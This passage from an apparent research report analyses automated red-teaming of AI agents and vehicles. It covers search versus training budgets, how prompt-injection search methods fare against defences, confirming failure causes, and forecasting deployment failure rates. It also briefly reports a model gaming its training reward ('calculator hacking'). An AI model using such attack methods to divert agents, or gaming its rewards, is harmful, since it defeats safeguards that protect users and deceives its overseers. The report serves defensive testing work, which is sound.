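For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an average of 0.75. Adding four steps that score 0.95 raises the average to 0.85, but the lowest score is still 0.3. When the team used the lowest step score as the overall score, the search found one successful edit instead of 44. Averaging the step scores therefore explained nearly all the failures in the ten cells. On a harder set of problems, the same change reduced the successes only from 41 to 19, so padding was probably not the only cause there. However, the largest gain fell from 0.232 to 0.020.

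The number of filled cells also didn't measure severity. On another model, every cell contained a success, but the largest increase in score was 0.005, compared with 0.294 on the Qwen model. A search with high coverage can still miss a serious failure in the remaining cells. In a simulated grid of 576 cells, Shihab and Afrin repaired the 96% that the search had reached, and the worst remaining cell still had 62% of the original maximum severity.

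With the same number of tests, quality-diversity search found successes in 40% of the cells, while random edits and trying every cell in turn each reached 48%. This is weak evidence about larger grids, because 25 cells are few enough to try them all.

Failures in several of T-MAP's 64 cells may also share a cause, since its search reuses what worked in one cell to fill another. This is efficient, but one fix may be enough for both cells. *OpenRT* gives Rainbow Teaming, the grid-based method that EvoFlint extends, a diversity score below 0.001 because its prompts were almost identical across different requests. That result may depend on how the comparison ran the method, but it shows that a grid doesn't guarantee varied prompts.

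### Letting the search form its own groups

*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes ToxSearch-S, which looks for prompts that produce toxic replies. It groups prompts into *species* as the search proceeds, rather than using a fixed grid. A new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' best member, and otherwise goes into a reserve. The distance combines input and behaviour, with a weight of 0.7 on the prompt's embedding and 0.3 on a set of toxicity-related scores for the reply. The search chooses parents by species, which keeps several groups developing at once, and stops breeding from a species that no longer improves.

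Over five runs, the highest toxicity score was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. The prompts also covered more topics with species. Shelar and Desell measured this partly by the effective number of topics, e^H, where H is the entropy before normalisation. The 10–1–1 split in the earlier example would count as 1.8 topics and the 4–4–4 split as 3.

The follow-up, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), did not reproduce the higher toxicity. Each method had about 1,000 evaluations and seven runs, and peak scores with and without species did not differ significantly. The follow-up also included RainbowPlus, which uses a grid. Among the 50 most toxic prompts from each run, those from RainbowPlus had a greater average embedding distance, but those from ToxSearch-S formed more clusters.

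Shelar and Desell interpret this as two kinds of diversity, wide spread and many separate groups. But their cluster count is a questionable measure of diversity, because a cluster needed at least three similar prompts. Sixteen sets of three near-copies would therefore score higher, with 16 clusters, than fifty completely different prompts, which would have none.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) shows how much the number of species depends on the grouping rule. The study applied four rules to the same 3,139 prompts. Two rules measured similarity by embedding distance, and two used a model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other. For each measure, one rule grouped prompts around a leader and the other linked neighbouring prompts into chains.

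| Similarity measure | Grouping | Species | Prompts left ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Around a leader | 356 | 30% |
| Embedding distance | Chains of neighbours | 167 | 25% |
| Mutual implication | Around a leader | 463 | 50% |
| Mutual implication | Chains of neighbours | 10 | 39% |

The last rule also required more neighbours before it started a group. Of the prompts it grouped, 96% went into one species and 81% were off-topic for their species. Chaining can cause this because it joins A to C through B, even when A and C have little in common.

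The number of species didn't predict success either. In ten searches of 2,000 evaluations each, the two chain rules ended with medians of 55 and 2 species, but the median score of their top prompts was 0.80 for both. Those prompts differed in the topics they covered. Among the highest-scoring results with embedding distance, 21 species covered 20 topics. With mutual implication, 70 ungrouped prompts covered only seven topics, and 34 of those prompts were associated with one starting prompt. Shelar and Desell sensibly recommend reporting scores, species, prompt diversity and topic coverage together.

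### Counting confirmed causes

Parameter distance also works for numerical features of agent tests, such as the number of files in a folder, if the tester first scales them to comparable ranges. A rough equivalent of trajectory coverage is the number of distinct tool-call sequences. Cluster coverage on equal-sized samples is probably the most useful of these measures for agents, because it works on any text record of a run. But all of them are better for deciding which failures to examine first than for counting bugs.

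A better final count would be the number of distinct causes that testers have confirmed by fixing them or by making a controlled change to the test. Shihab and Afrin's padding comparison is a good example to follow. Suppose a search finds 40 wrong payments in eight clusters. The tester picks two from each cluster and reruns them after giving November's file a name that doesn't resemble December's. If some of the failures stop, the similar names were a cause of them. The tester then tries a shorter file list on the same 16 tests. If every failure stops under at least one of the two changes, the sample contains two confirmed causes, even though it came from eight clusters.

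Agents vary between runs, so one rerun without the failure is not enough to show that a change prevented it. A failure that normally happens half the time has a 3% chance of not appearing in five reruns. Running each of the 16 tests five times unchanged and five times with each of two changes takes 240 runs. That would cost about $2 to $10 at T-MAP's prices, or take 20 hours in a driving simulator at five minutes a run. If the failures happened only 5% of the time, the tester would need 59 runs of each version instead of five, or about 2,800 in total, so it would be worth simplifying the tests first.

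The change also has to be narrow, because a broad one such as deleting November's bill would stop every repeat payment, whatever its cause. Some failures need two conditions, such as similar names and a vague request, and removing either one stops them. The tester should count such a failure once, under the change the developers intend to make.

Retraining the model can confirm that a weakness is fixable, but it is a poor way to separate causes because it may change many behaviours at once. When Shihab and Afrin retrained the Qwen model on successful edits, the share of problems with a successful edit fell from 15% to between 4% and 7%. Edits from random search, from trying every cell, or from only the strongest attacks worked at least as well for retraining as the varied edits from the grid, as one would expect if nearly all the edits exploited the same weakness.

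## Dividing a fixed budget between search and learning

Training and confirming the causes of failures both use runs that could have gone into finding more failures. To divide a fixed budget sensibly among the three, a tester has to count them all in the same unit.

### What to count

The full testing budget includes runs of the target, the tester's own model calls, the judge's calls, any training, and the reruns that confirm failures. Published budgets usually include only the target runs, and sometimes not all of those. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red can use a tool to query the defender repeatedly and compare variants of an attack before it submits one. A success rate per submitted attack leaves out these practice queries.

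Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr give enough detail in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* to count most of the model calls and test runs. They used Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which a language model writes several variants of each candidate text and a judge model picks the ones to develop further. Their settings allow up to about 100 candidates per search, and each candidate requires one call each to the writer, the target and the judge. They ran four searches for each of 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, then tried each resulting text six times, for 24 confirmation runs per pair and 1,920 in all.

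The share of runs used for confirmation depends on the target. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a search often succeeded with its first or second candidate, so confirming the result took more runs than finding it. But a full set of four searches can try about 400 candidates, in which case the 24 confirmation runs are about 6% of the total.

During the search, the judge scored only the agent's first response. This uses less of the budget than a complete run but is less reliable. The judge identified every real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it predicted on Qwen3-4B and 29.4% of those on GPT-5 were real. A search stops when the judge's score passes a threshold, so a false positive can end it before it finds a real success.

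For texts meant to work across many tasks, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the writer raised the success rate against a GPT-5 agent from 0.4% to 4.7%. GPT-5 therefore costs less per success unless it makes each run about 12 times as expensive.

Simulator hours are a natural unit for the budget in driving and flying tests, and money is a natural unit for language-model agents. Counting runs also works if each run uses about the same amount of time or money.

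### When training pays for itself

Suppose the total budget is B and training costs F. Search finds p failures per unit of budget, and the trained tester finds q. Search alone finds pB failures. The trained tester has only B − F left for testing, so it finds q(B − F). It comes out ahead if

q(B − F) > pB

Dividing both sides by qB and rearranging gives

F/B < 1 − p/q

The largest share of the budget that training can take without a loss therefore depends only on how much better the trained tester is.

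| Trained tester's yield, relative to search | Largest share for training |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9% |
| 1.5 times | 33% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 5 times | 80% |
| 10 times | 90% |

If q is no higher than p, training is never worthwhile. That was the case when GARL's inventors adapted it to cars, where it did no better than genetic search.

Reusing a trained tester makes its training easier to justify. If it serves n campaigns with a budget of B each, the left side becomes F/(nB). If the tester trains against the real target, as Dynasto's agent did, the failures it finds during training also count and belong on the left side of the first inequality.

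The rule assumes a fixed amount of training, but a tester can usually choose how long to train. The best time to stop is when a little more training would raise the yield by the same proportion as it reduces the remaining budget. If 5,000 runs are left, training for another 100 uses 2% of them, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the yield by more than 2% of its current value, for instance from 4% to 4.1%.

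### GARL's 12 hours of training

GARL's sessions took slightly longer than genetic search's, so comparing violations per hour is fairer. On the Court map, Liang and colleagues found about 82 violations in 12 hours with GARL and 57 in 11 hours with genetic search alone.

| | Court | Lawn |
|---|---|---|
| GARL, violations per hour (q) | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Genetic search alone, violations per hour (p) | 5.2 | 3.4 |
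| Largest share for training (1 − p/q) | 25% | 41% |
| Budget at which 12 hours of training breaks even | 49 hours | 29 hours |

A team with one map and a day of simulator time would therefore find more violations with genetic search. GARL benefits from a second map because the same training serves both. Training followed by one session on each map takes 36 hours and finds about 151 violations, while genetic search would find about 154 in the same time, split evenly between the maps. With a second session on each map, the total rises to 60 hours and GARL leads by about 302 violations to 256.

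This calculation assumes that both yields stay constant. The runs to the tenth violation provide a rough check for genetic search. It took 73 runs on Court and 113 on Lawn, compared with the 70 and 108 expected from its average rate. These figures show no sign of a slow start, but they don't cover long searches. In 49 hours, genetic search would make about 1,800 runs, more than four times as many as in any session of the study. Its yield might rise as the population improves, or fall as it uses up the easily reached violations.

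The break-even points are also imprecise. If GARL's lead on Court is off by one standard error, about 1.5 percentage points, the break-even budget could be anywhere from 40 to 65 hours. The lead also includes any contribution from GARL's special mutation, which is unrelated to training.

Counting violations also treats them all as equally valuable. Genetic search never found the two failure types that depend on an object moving under the drone at the right moment. It made 2,400 runs over both maps and three repeats, so its rate p for either type is probably below 0.125% and may be zero. If p is zero, training is worthwhile as soon as the budget exceeds what the training itself uses. Even with a 24-hour budget, a team that cares about the planner crash should train the agent, though genetic search is the better choice for finding as many violations as possible.

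### Search against trained testers on agents

*AutoDojo* makes the most direct comparison on agents. Its search keeps a leaderboard of injected texts. In each iteration, Gemini 3.1 Pro analyzes why the leading texts worked or failed, then writes a new one. The search gives the new text a graded score, the number of user requests in which it diverts the agent.

*AutoDojo* compares this search with four other methods, including the trained testers RL-Hammer and PISmith, on an agent that uses GPT-4o-mini. Every method had the same number of target runs, equal to six iterations of AutoDojo's search. The table gives success rates for four of the set-ups, and the best rival in each may be any of the four other methods.

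| Defence | AutoDojo's search | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 23.1% |
| DataFilter, a model that removes injected instructions | 33.4% | 5.7% |
| PIGuard, a classifier that flags injected text | 28.0% | 18.1% |
| Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls | 7.7% | 5.1% |

AutoDojo's search did best against every defence except DRIFT, which checks the agent's actions against a plan. It tied with PISmith against ROPE, which blocks tool calls that use values from untrusted text.

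This budget was far too small for the trained testers. The benchmark has 389 test cases, so six iterations take roughly 2,300 runs if each iteration tries every case once. PISmith's published training uses 280 combinations of tasks, with 16 attempts at each and ten passes, for a total of 44,800 runs, or about 19 times this budget. The matched comparison shows that a few thousand runs are better used for search than for training from scratch, but it does not show what a fully trained tester can do.

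*AutoDojo* therefore also includes a comparison in which both trained testers had their full published training. PISmith improved substantially, but AutoDojo's search was still the strongest against eight defences. PISmith had the larger budget this time, but it had trained on office tasks and was then tested on banking, messaging and travel tasks, while AutoDojo's search worked directly on the tasks in the evaluation. *AutoDojo* leaves the office tasks out of its own evaluation because the agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, so those tasks may have given PISmith little to learn from.

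The search also had help outside its stated budget, because its leaderboard starts with existing attacks, including texts written by RL-Hammer. *AutoDojo* defines the matched budget as six iterations and does not report counting the runs that trained RL-Hammer. The search must also score the starting texts before the first iteration, which would add 50% more runs if there are three texts. The result is therefore evidence for using search to improve a trained tester's output, as well as for using search instead of training.

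On the undefended agent, the benchmark's fixed, hand-written attack succeeded 58.6% of the time, more often than any of the adaptive methods. AutoDojo's search scored lower partly because it had to return a new text, even if one of its starting texts was better. A tester should try the known attacks before spending the budget on search or training.

More search soon brought smaller gains. Against PIGuard, the success rate was 26.0% after two iterations, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after 12. Success rates on banking and messaging tasks had stopped rising by the sixth iteration, so a tester could have saved runs by stopping early on those tasks. Most of the gains on travel tasks came after the sixth iteration.

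### Comparisons that favour learning

*Red-TTT* (2026) reports an advantage for learning on a small budget, though on chat models rather than agents. Its tester updates its weights while it attacks. With 120 queries for each harmful behaviour, it elicited 23% to 69% of the behaviours that the same tester had failed to elicit with frozen weights, depending on the models. Some of these successes are probably luck, since another 120 queries with frozen weights would also elicit a few behaviours that the first 120 missed. But luck doesn't explain the result on one target, where the frozen tester's success on these hard cases levelled off while the learning tester's kept rising. The budget counts only queries, not the computation used for the updates.

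The result also depends on which search method the trained tester is compared with. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), two standard search methods, PAIR and TAP, succeeded on only 1% and 8% of prompt-injection tests against GPT-5-nano. PIMiner, a search agent with a memory of earlier attempts, performed about as well as the trained testers without a new training run for each target. A team that compared training only with PAIR would conclude that training was worthwhile almost regardless of how much of the budget it used.

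Results conflict on whether feedback helps a tester that does not learn. PAIR and TAP, which refine their attacks using the target's replies, did worse than independent attempts in *Red-TTT*. OpenAI found the opposite with an untrained internal model, which succeeded more often when it could query the defender repeatedly and use the replies than when it spent the same number of queries on independent attempts. The gap grew with the number of queries. OpenAI's tester could choose its own search procedure, which may explain the difference.

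### Robust targets

Hofer and colleagues' search had a success rate of only 4.5% to 4.7% against GPT-5, and AutoDojo's had 1.8% against an undefended agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5. Trained testers have done much better on some robust targets. One succeeded in 18.3% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Terra after training on two easier models. Neither search study included Terra, so these figures don't show that training beats search on the same target. They do suggest that training is most likely to be worthwhile where search almost never succeeds. There, p/q is close to zero for any trained tester that works at all, so the rule allows a large share of the budget for training, although getting past the cold start is difficult.

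Search results can also be reused. Hofer and colleagues searched for texts tailored to one pair of tasks and for general texts developed on 18 pairs. Against GPT-5, both kinds succeeded in just under 5% of runs, but the general texts worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs and the tailored ones on about 14%. A tailored search took 0.6 hours on average, or 48 hours for all 80 pairs, while a search for a general text took 2.4 hours. If those averages hold for GPT-5, the general texts worked on about twice as many pairs for a twentieth of the search time. They never worked on travel tasks, which the search had not included, so they can be reused only on the kinds of task they were developed on.

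### More restarts or longer searches

After setting the budget for search, a tester can run one long search or restart several shorter ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared these options for three evolutionary methods that use a language model to write programs. They ran each method 40 times for 200 iterations on each task, then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every smaller combination of restarts and iterations.

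The best combination of restarts and iterations varied widely. With about 800 proposals for a program that schedules language-model requests, the method OpenEvolve did best with 36 restarts of 22 iterations each, while another method, EvoX, did best with four restarts of 196. On a different task, AdaEvolve gained nothing after 40 iterations, so a longer search would have wasted runs that could have gone into restarts.

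Some of these optimal splits make little difference, however. EvoX's expected score on the scheduling task was 26.254 with one restart and 26.256 with 40, so almost any split would have worked about as well. The changes in ranking are more important. On a data-transfer task, EvoX was the worst of the three methods with one restart and the best with 40, so a red-teaming team that tries each method once could easily choose the wrong one.

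More restarts also find more flaws in the score. On a task of scheduling 100 transactions, two of AdaEvolve's 40 searches produced a schedule with only one transaction, which the evaluator accepted and gave about four times the best previous score. Ten of the 40 searches chosen at random would have had a 44% chance of including at least one of those two. A red-teamer who adds restarts should therefore expect more false alarms and check the highest scores first.

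Oved and colleagues leave open how to predict the best split without first trying many combinations. When failures are rare and the score is yes-or-no, the split makes no difference until the search finds its first failure, because before then it has nothing to improve.

### Moving the budget during the search

A tester can also begin with one kind of test and switch when the results slow down. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, did something similar with U-Fuzz, which looks for cases where an agent has the right information in its long-term memory but misuses it, for example by continuing to use an old address after the user has given it a new one. U-Fuzz can reword the user's question or change the memory's contents.

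Rewording takes little work because it can reuse an existing memory. It found failures quickly, then ran out of useful variations. Changing the memory started more slowly because each test needs a new memory state, but it kept finding failures that rewording could not. The table shows the average number of distinct failures in 8,000 runs on four memory systems.

| Memory system | Random changes | Rewording only | Memory changes only | Both |
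|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 45.3 |
| A-Mem | 21.7 | 57.0 | 48.3 | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 18.7 | 39.7 | 51.3 | 62.0 |
| MemOS | 15.0 | 41.3 | 27.3 | 53.7 |

Using both rewording and memory changes found 21% to 37% more failures than the better method alone, on the same number of runs. Rewording was not always the better method, so a tester could not safely have picked one in advance. Meng and colleagues count only valid runs in the budget, not the work of writing and checking the changes, so they probably understate the effort that memory changes take.

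U-Fuzz also searches without using the verdicts. It develops tests that make the agent retrieve new memories or new combinations of them, whether or not the agent fails. A wrong verdict therefore can't affect the search, though it can still distort the final count.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) set its schedule in advance. It tested whether models stick to an assigned role, such as a tutor who must not hand over complete solutions. Each campaign had eight rounds of 30 simulated conversations. In every round, 15% of the budget went to scenarios based on existing material. Over the campaign, the share for unexplored types of user behaviour fell from 40% to 25% (from about 12 conversations per round to 8), while the share for variations on earlier violations rose from 45% to 60% (from about 14 to 18).

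RoleFUZZER covered at least 89% of its 64 combinations of user behaviour and rule. A language model that invented difficult users without this grid covered 39% to 69% and found fewer types of failure. In the campaigns where choosing combinations at random also passed 90% coverage, it took 193 conversations on average, compared with 116 for RoleFUZZER. But Ghate and colleagues didn't try other shares, so the experiment supports using the grid and the targeting but doesn't show that this schedule is better than others.

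To confirm a clear violation, the team also counted how often the model broke the same rule in variations of the scenario. One model, acting as a job interviewer, did so in 61% of them. Testing variations takes more effort than repeating the same test, but it also shows whether the failure depends on the exact wording.

The schedule would not suit rare failures, however. Many of these violations were very common. In the tutor role, Qwen3-32B clearly broke the rule about complete solutions in 83.6% of conversations, so there were plenty of failures to vary after the first round. If only one conversation in 1,000 failed, there would be a 79% chance that none of the 240 did. For rare failures, the shift from exploring to exploiting should depend on whether the search has found something to exploit, not on the round number.

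A *bandit* algorithm adjusts the shares by giving more attempts to options that have succeeded while still trying the others. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses one to choose the ingredients of each attack. An aggressive setting succeeded more often, but a more cautious one used a much wider range of ingredients, which is the same tradeoff as between plain and diversified search.

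*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) applies a similar idea to training. The method starts with several partly trained robot controllers and a limited number of further interactions. After each round of training, it forecasts how well each controller could perform, allowing for uncertainty, and continues with the most promising one. In simulated robotics tasks, this worked better than choosing one controller at the start or dividing the budget equally. A red-teamer could choose between search and training in the same way, by comparing their recent yields every few hundred runs, but this is only an analogy because the study did not test red-teaming.

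None of these studies fixes a total budget and varies the share that goes to training. *Red-TTT* compares learning with no learning, *AutoDojo* uses two amounts of training with different totals, and *Dynasto* compares training for all of its runs with training for three quarters of them. A more useful experiment would give training 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the same budget and count the confirmed causes at each share.

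### A procedure for 10,000 runs

Until someone runs that experiment, a tester has to rely on arithmetic. The procedure below is this report's own, and no study has tested it. It assumes a budget of 10,000 runs of roughly equal cost, a failure rate of one in 1,000 for random tests, and a learner that trains on groups of 16 attempts.

Training from the first run would waste the budget. The budget would allow 625 groups of runs, but only about 10 would contain a success to learn from. Random testing would find about 10 failures with the same number of runs. The alternative is to search first and decide later whether to train.

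| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Pilot with random tests | 500 |
| Search | 4,000 |
| Check whether training could work | 320 |
| More search, or training and then testing | 3,680 |
| Confirmation | 1,500 |

1. **Reserve the confirmation runs.** The 1,500 runs are enough to repeat 25 tests 59 times each, as failures that happen in 5% of runs require. Failures that happen half the time need far fewer repeats, which leaves runs for testing their causes.

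2. **Run the pilot.** It has only a 39% chance of containing a failure, but it measures the cost of a run and the judge's false-alarm rate, and shows whether a graded score can tell the tests apart. If none of the 500 runs fails, the failure rate is probably below 0.6%. At that rate, fewer than one group in ten would be useful, so the pilot is already enough to rule out immediate training. Its tests then become the first population of the search.

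3. **Search.** Even if the search does no better than random testing, the first 4,500 runs have a 99% chance of containing at least one failure. If it finds failures 2.5 times as often, which was STELLAR's average advantage, the tester can expect about ten. After the first few failures, it makes sense to start separate searches from different ones and drop any that stop finding new types.

4. **Check whether the tester can learn.** Give the tester the failures found so far, keep its weights frozen, and let it make 16 attempts at each of 20 varied tasks. Then count the groups that contain both successes and failures, since the average success rate can be misleading. Training is worth considering if at least ten of the 20 groups are mixed, which corresponds to a success rate of about 4% if the tasks are equally difficult.

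5. **Compare training with more search.** The success rate in step 4 also estimates what the tester would find without training, so it can serve as p in the break-even rule. If training takes 1,600 of the remaining 3,680 runs, the trained tester has 2,080 left and must find failures 1.77 times as often to break even.

The table shows step 5 applied to three possible results of the check, assuming that all tasks are equally difficult and that the success rate stays constant without training.

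| Success rate in the check | Useful groups in 1,600 training runs | Failures from 3,680 runs without training | Success rate needed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 4 | 0.18% |
| 0.5% | 8 | 18 | 0.88% |
| 4.2% | 50 | 155 | 7.4% |

In the first two rows, training would have almost no failures to learn from, so the tester should keep searching. In the last row, training could work, but the tester would find about 155 failures without it, and many of them would probably share a cause. For a single campaign, it is usually better to use the runs that training would take to look for different failures.

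Reusing the trained tester can change the decision. If it is also used to test three later versions of the agent, with 3,680 runs for each, the success rate it needs falls from 7.4% to 4.7%. This holds only if the tester still works on those versions, which can be checked by running a few hundred attempts with its weights frozen.

Fifty useful groups may still be too few, since PISmith and SIRAJ each used tens of thousands of training runs. A team with 10,000 runs per campaign would probably have to pool several campaigns to train a good tester. In the meantime, it can save every confirmed failure, because a model can learn to imitate them without any new target runs. SIRAJ trained a model this way, though with a much larger collection.

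The stage sizes are a judgement, and a team should adjust them to its own costs. A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 425 of the 8,500 runs before confirmation, so someone would have to check the flagged records before spending any of the reserve on reruns. With a fixed check on the agent's actions instead, the whole reserve can go to measuring failure rates and testing causes.

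If the pilot and search find nothing in 4,500 runs, the failure rate is probably below 0.07%, and the tester should skip the check in step 4. Training against this target would have almost no successes to learn from. The remaining runs are better used to try a more informative score, a different encoding, or an easier target whose failures might carry over to this one.

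## What failures found in testing say about the deployed agent

After 10,000 runs of search and confirmation, a team has a list of real failures, but the list doesn't show how often each one will happen to users. A confirmed failure proves that the agent can fail in that way. How often it does so depends partly on how often users create the conditions that cause the failure.

### Why a search's failure rate is not a deployment rate

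Let p(x) be the share of real use that situation x makes up, and f(x) the chance that the agent fails in it. Then

deployment failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x), summed over all situations

A search measures f for the tests it runs, but it doesn't measure p. Suppose it finds that the agent pays the wrong bill 30% of the time when a folder holds two bills with nearly identical names. The search results would be the same however common such folders are in real use, but users would encounter the failure in 3% of requests if one real folder in ten is like this, and in 0.003% if one in 10,000 is.

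The search's failure rate is not an upper limit either. Schroder and colleagues' fixed scenarios made closely related landing software fail more often than GARL's search did.

High failure rates also limit what the vehicle studies can show about rare failures. The drone failed in roughly a fifth of GARL's runs. On one map, it failed in about one run in eleven even under random testing, which was enough to find a failure within half an hour. The best evidence on rarer failures is the planner crash that genetic search never found. Researchers have mostly not tested whether combining search and learning still helps when the agent fails once in 1,000 runs.

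### Weighting failures by how common their conditions are

*Importance sampling* lets a tester over-represent dangerous situations and still estimate the failure rate in deployment. The tester chooses situation x with a known probability q(x), then multiplies each failure by the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of x in deployment. A failure in a situation that is 25 times as common in testing as in deployment therefore counts as 1/25 of a failure.

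In this invented example, 2% of real folders contain look-alike names, and the tester puts them in half of the tests.

| Folder | Share of real use | Share of tests | Weight | Runs | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike names | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 500 | 50 |
| Ordinary names | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 500 | 0 |

The agent failed in 5% of the tests, but the weighted estimate of its failure rate in deployment is (50 × 0.04 + 0 × 1.96) / 1,000, or 0.2%. At that rate, 1,000 random tests would find only about two failures. If ordinary folders never cause the failure, matching the precision of the weighted estimate would take about 26,000 random tests.

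The estimate depends on that condition, because a single wrong payment in an ordinary folder would have a weight of 1.96 and double the estimate. If the tests had left out ordinary folders, no weighting could account for failures there. The estimate also depends on the assumed share of real folders that contain look-alike names. If that share is 4% instead of 2%, the true rate is twice the estimate.

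A genetic algorithm's results can't go straight into this formula because q, the chance that it produces a particular test, depends on all the tests it has already generated, and nobody knows its value. A tester can instead use the failures from the search to design a fixed sampling rule, then draw new tests from it. If half of those tests come from ordinary use, no weight can exceed 2. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* takes a similar approach, moving its sampling towards dangerous traffic in stages. On a simulated highway, it estimated the crash probability 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling.

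### Using a model of normal traffic

A driving test is a sequence of actions by other road users, so p has to cover whole sequences. Engineers estimate p from recorded traffic by fitting a model that gives the probability of each manoeuvre in each situation.

*Adaptive stress testing* uses such a model to look for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. A reinforcement learner controls the environment and tries to maximise

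Πₜ p(aₜ | sₜ), subject to the run ending in a failure

where aₜ is the environment's action at step t and sₜ is the state at that moment. The simulator reports the likelihood of each action and whether a failure has occurred, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out. The learner earns the logarithm of each likelihood, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If the run ends without a failure, the learner also loses reward in proportion to the miss distance, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). That penalty provides the near-miss signal that GARL's fitness lacked.

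Suppose a pedestrian can cause a collision in two ways. One requires a very rare movement with a probability of 0.0001 and two ordinary ones with a probability of 0.5 each. The other requires three slightly unusual movements, each with a probability of 0.1. The first sequence has a probability of 0.000025 and the second 0.001, so the learner favors the second, which is 40 times as likely. GARL would have no basis for choosing between them.

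The ACAS X tests found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results became part of the case for certifying the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning reached more probable failures than a tree search, and did so more efficiently. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) first found failures in a low-fidelity simulator, then trained the learner in a high-fidelity one. Training started near the end of a recorded failure and gradually moved to earlier starting points, which also helps with a cold start.

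The most likely failure is a good one to fix first, but the failure rate also includes the probability of all the other failures. A thousand different failures, each with a probability of one in a million, together add as much to that rate as a single failure with a probability of one in a thousand.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. This method becomes unstable in long runs because it multiplies the weights of all the steps. A weight of 1.05 at each of 200 steps gives a product of about 17,000, and a weight of 0.95 gives 0.00004. The researchers therefore make the background vehicles drive normally almost all the time, with a weight of exactly 1, and more aggressively only at critical moments.

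A neural network learns how aggressive to be at those moments. Nearly every step in ordinary training data is harmless and gives the network nothing to learn from, so Feng and colleagues delete the harmless steps and join up the critical ones. This is why the method is called "dense". They report estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than by normal driving, and they tested a real car among simulated traffic on physical tracks. The weights correct for the aggression, so the estimate applies to normal traffic as long as the traffic model is right.

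### What could replace the traffic model for agents

For a language-model agent, the nearest equivalent to recorded traffic is a log of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used logs of ChatGPT conversations to predict how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They took random conversations with the existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations were sampled at random, they already reflect the proportions of real use and need no weighting.

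The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The team also made predictions using OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 12 of these cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about as many as expected by chance.

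For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was at least as accurate on average as replaying conversations. Replaying was better mainly where rates had changed a lot, in 8 of 11 categories.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. The users' messages then matched those in deployment, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that didn't behave as they do in the product. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

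This is discouraging for agents, which work largely by using tools. The main study in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also covered only the next reply in ChatGPT conversations and left out the coding product Codex, though a separate experiment with simulated tools gave promising results. The paper presents the method as an addition to red-teaming, which seems right.

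Testers can also combine logs with red-teaming, using logs to estimate p, a condition's share of real use, and red-teaming to estimate f, the failure rate under that condition. If 200 of 10,000 logged folders contain look-alike names, p is about 2%, and the tester can measure f separately in such folders. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought to count in the logs.

Deliberate attacks have no natural frequency to estimate. An attacker who finds a text that works will send it again, so the probability of failure, p, depends on the attacker's choices and can change suddenly. A report on prompt injection is more useful if it gives the success rate per attempt and the chance of at least one success over many attempts. An attack that succeeds 0.05% of the time has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

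### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Replaying logs only reveals failures that occur in the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that occur only at a much larger scale. They start from the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response sampled from the model for a fixed prompt shows the unwanted behaviour, which is f(x) for a single prompt. A prompt that produced no failure when tried once may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 or one in ten, and knowing which is useful even before any failure has occurred.

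The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability P of each prompt in a small test set, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Along this line, −ln P shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The table shows an invented example in which that factor is 0.75.

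| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
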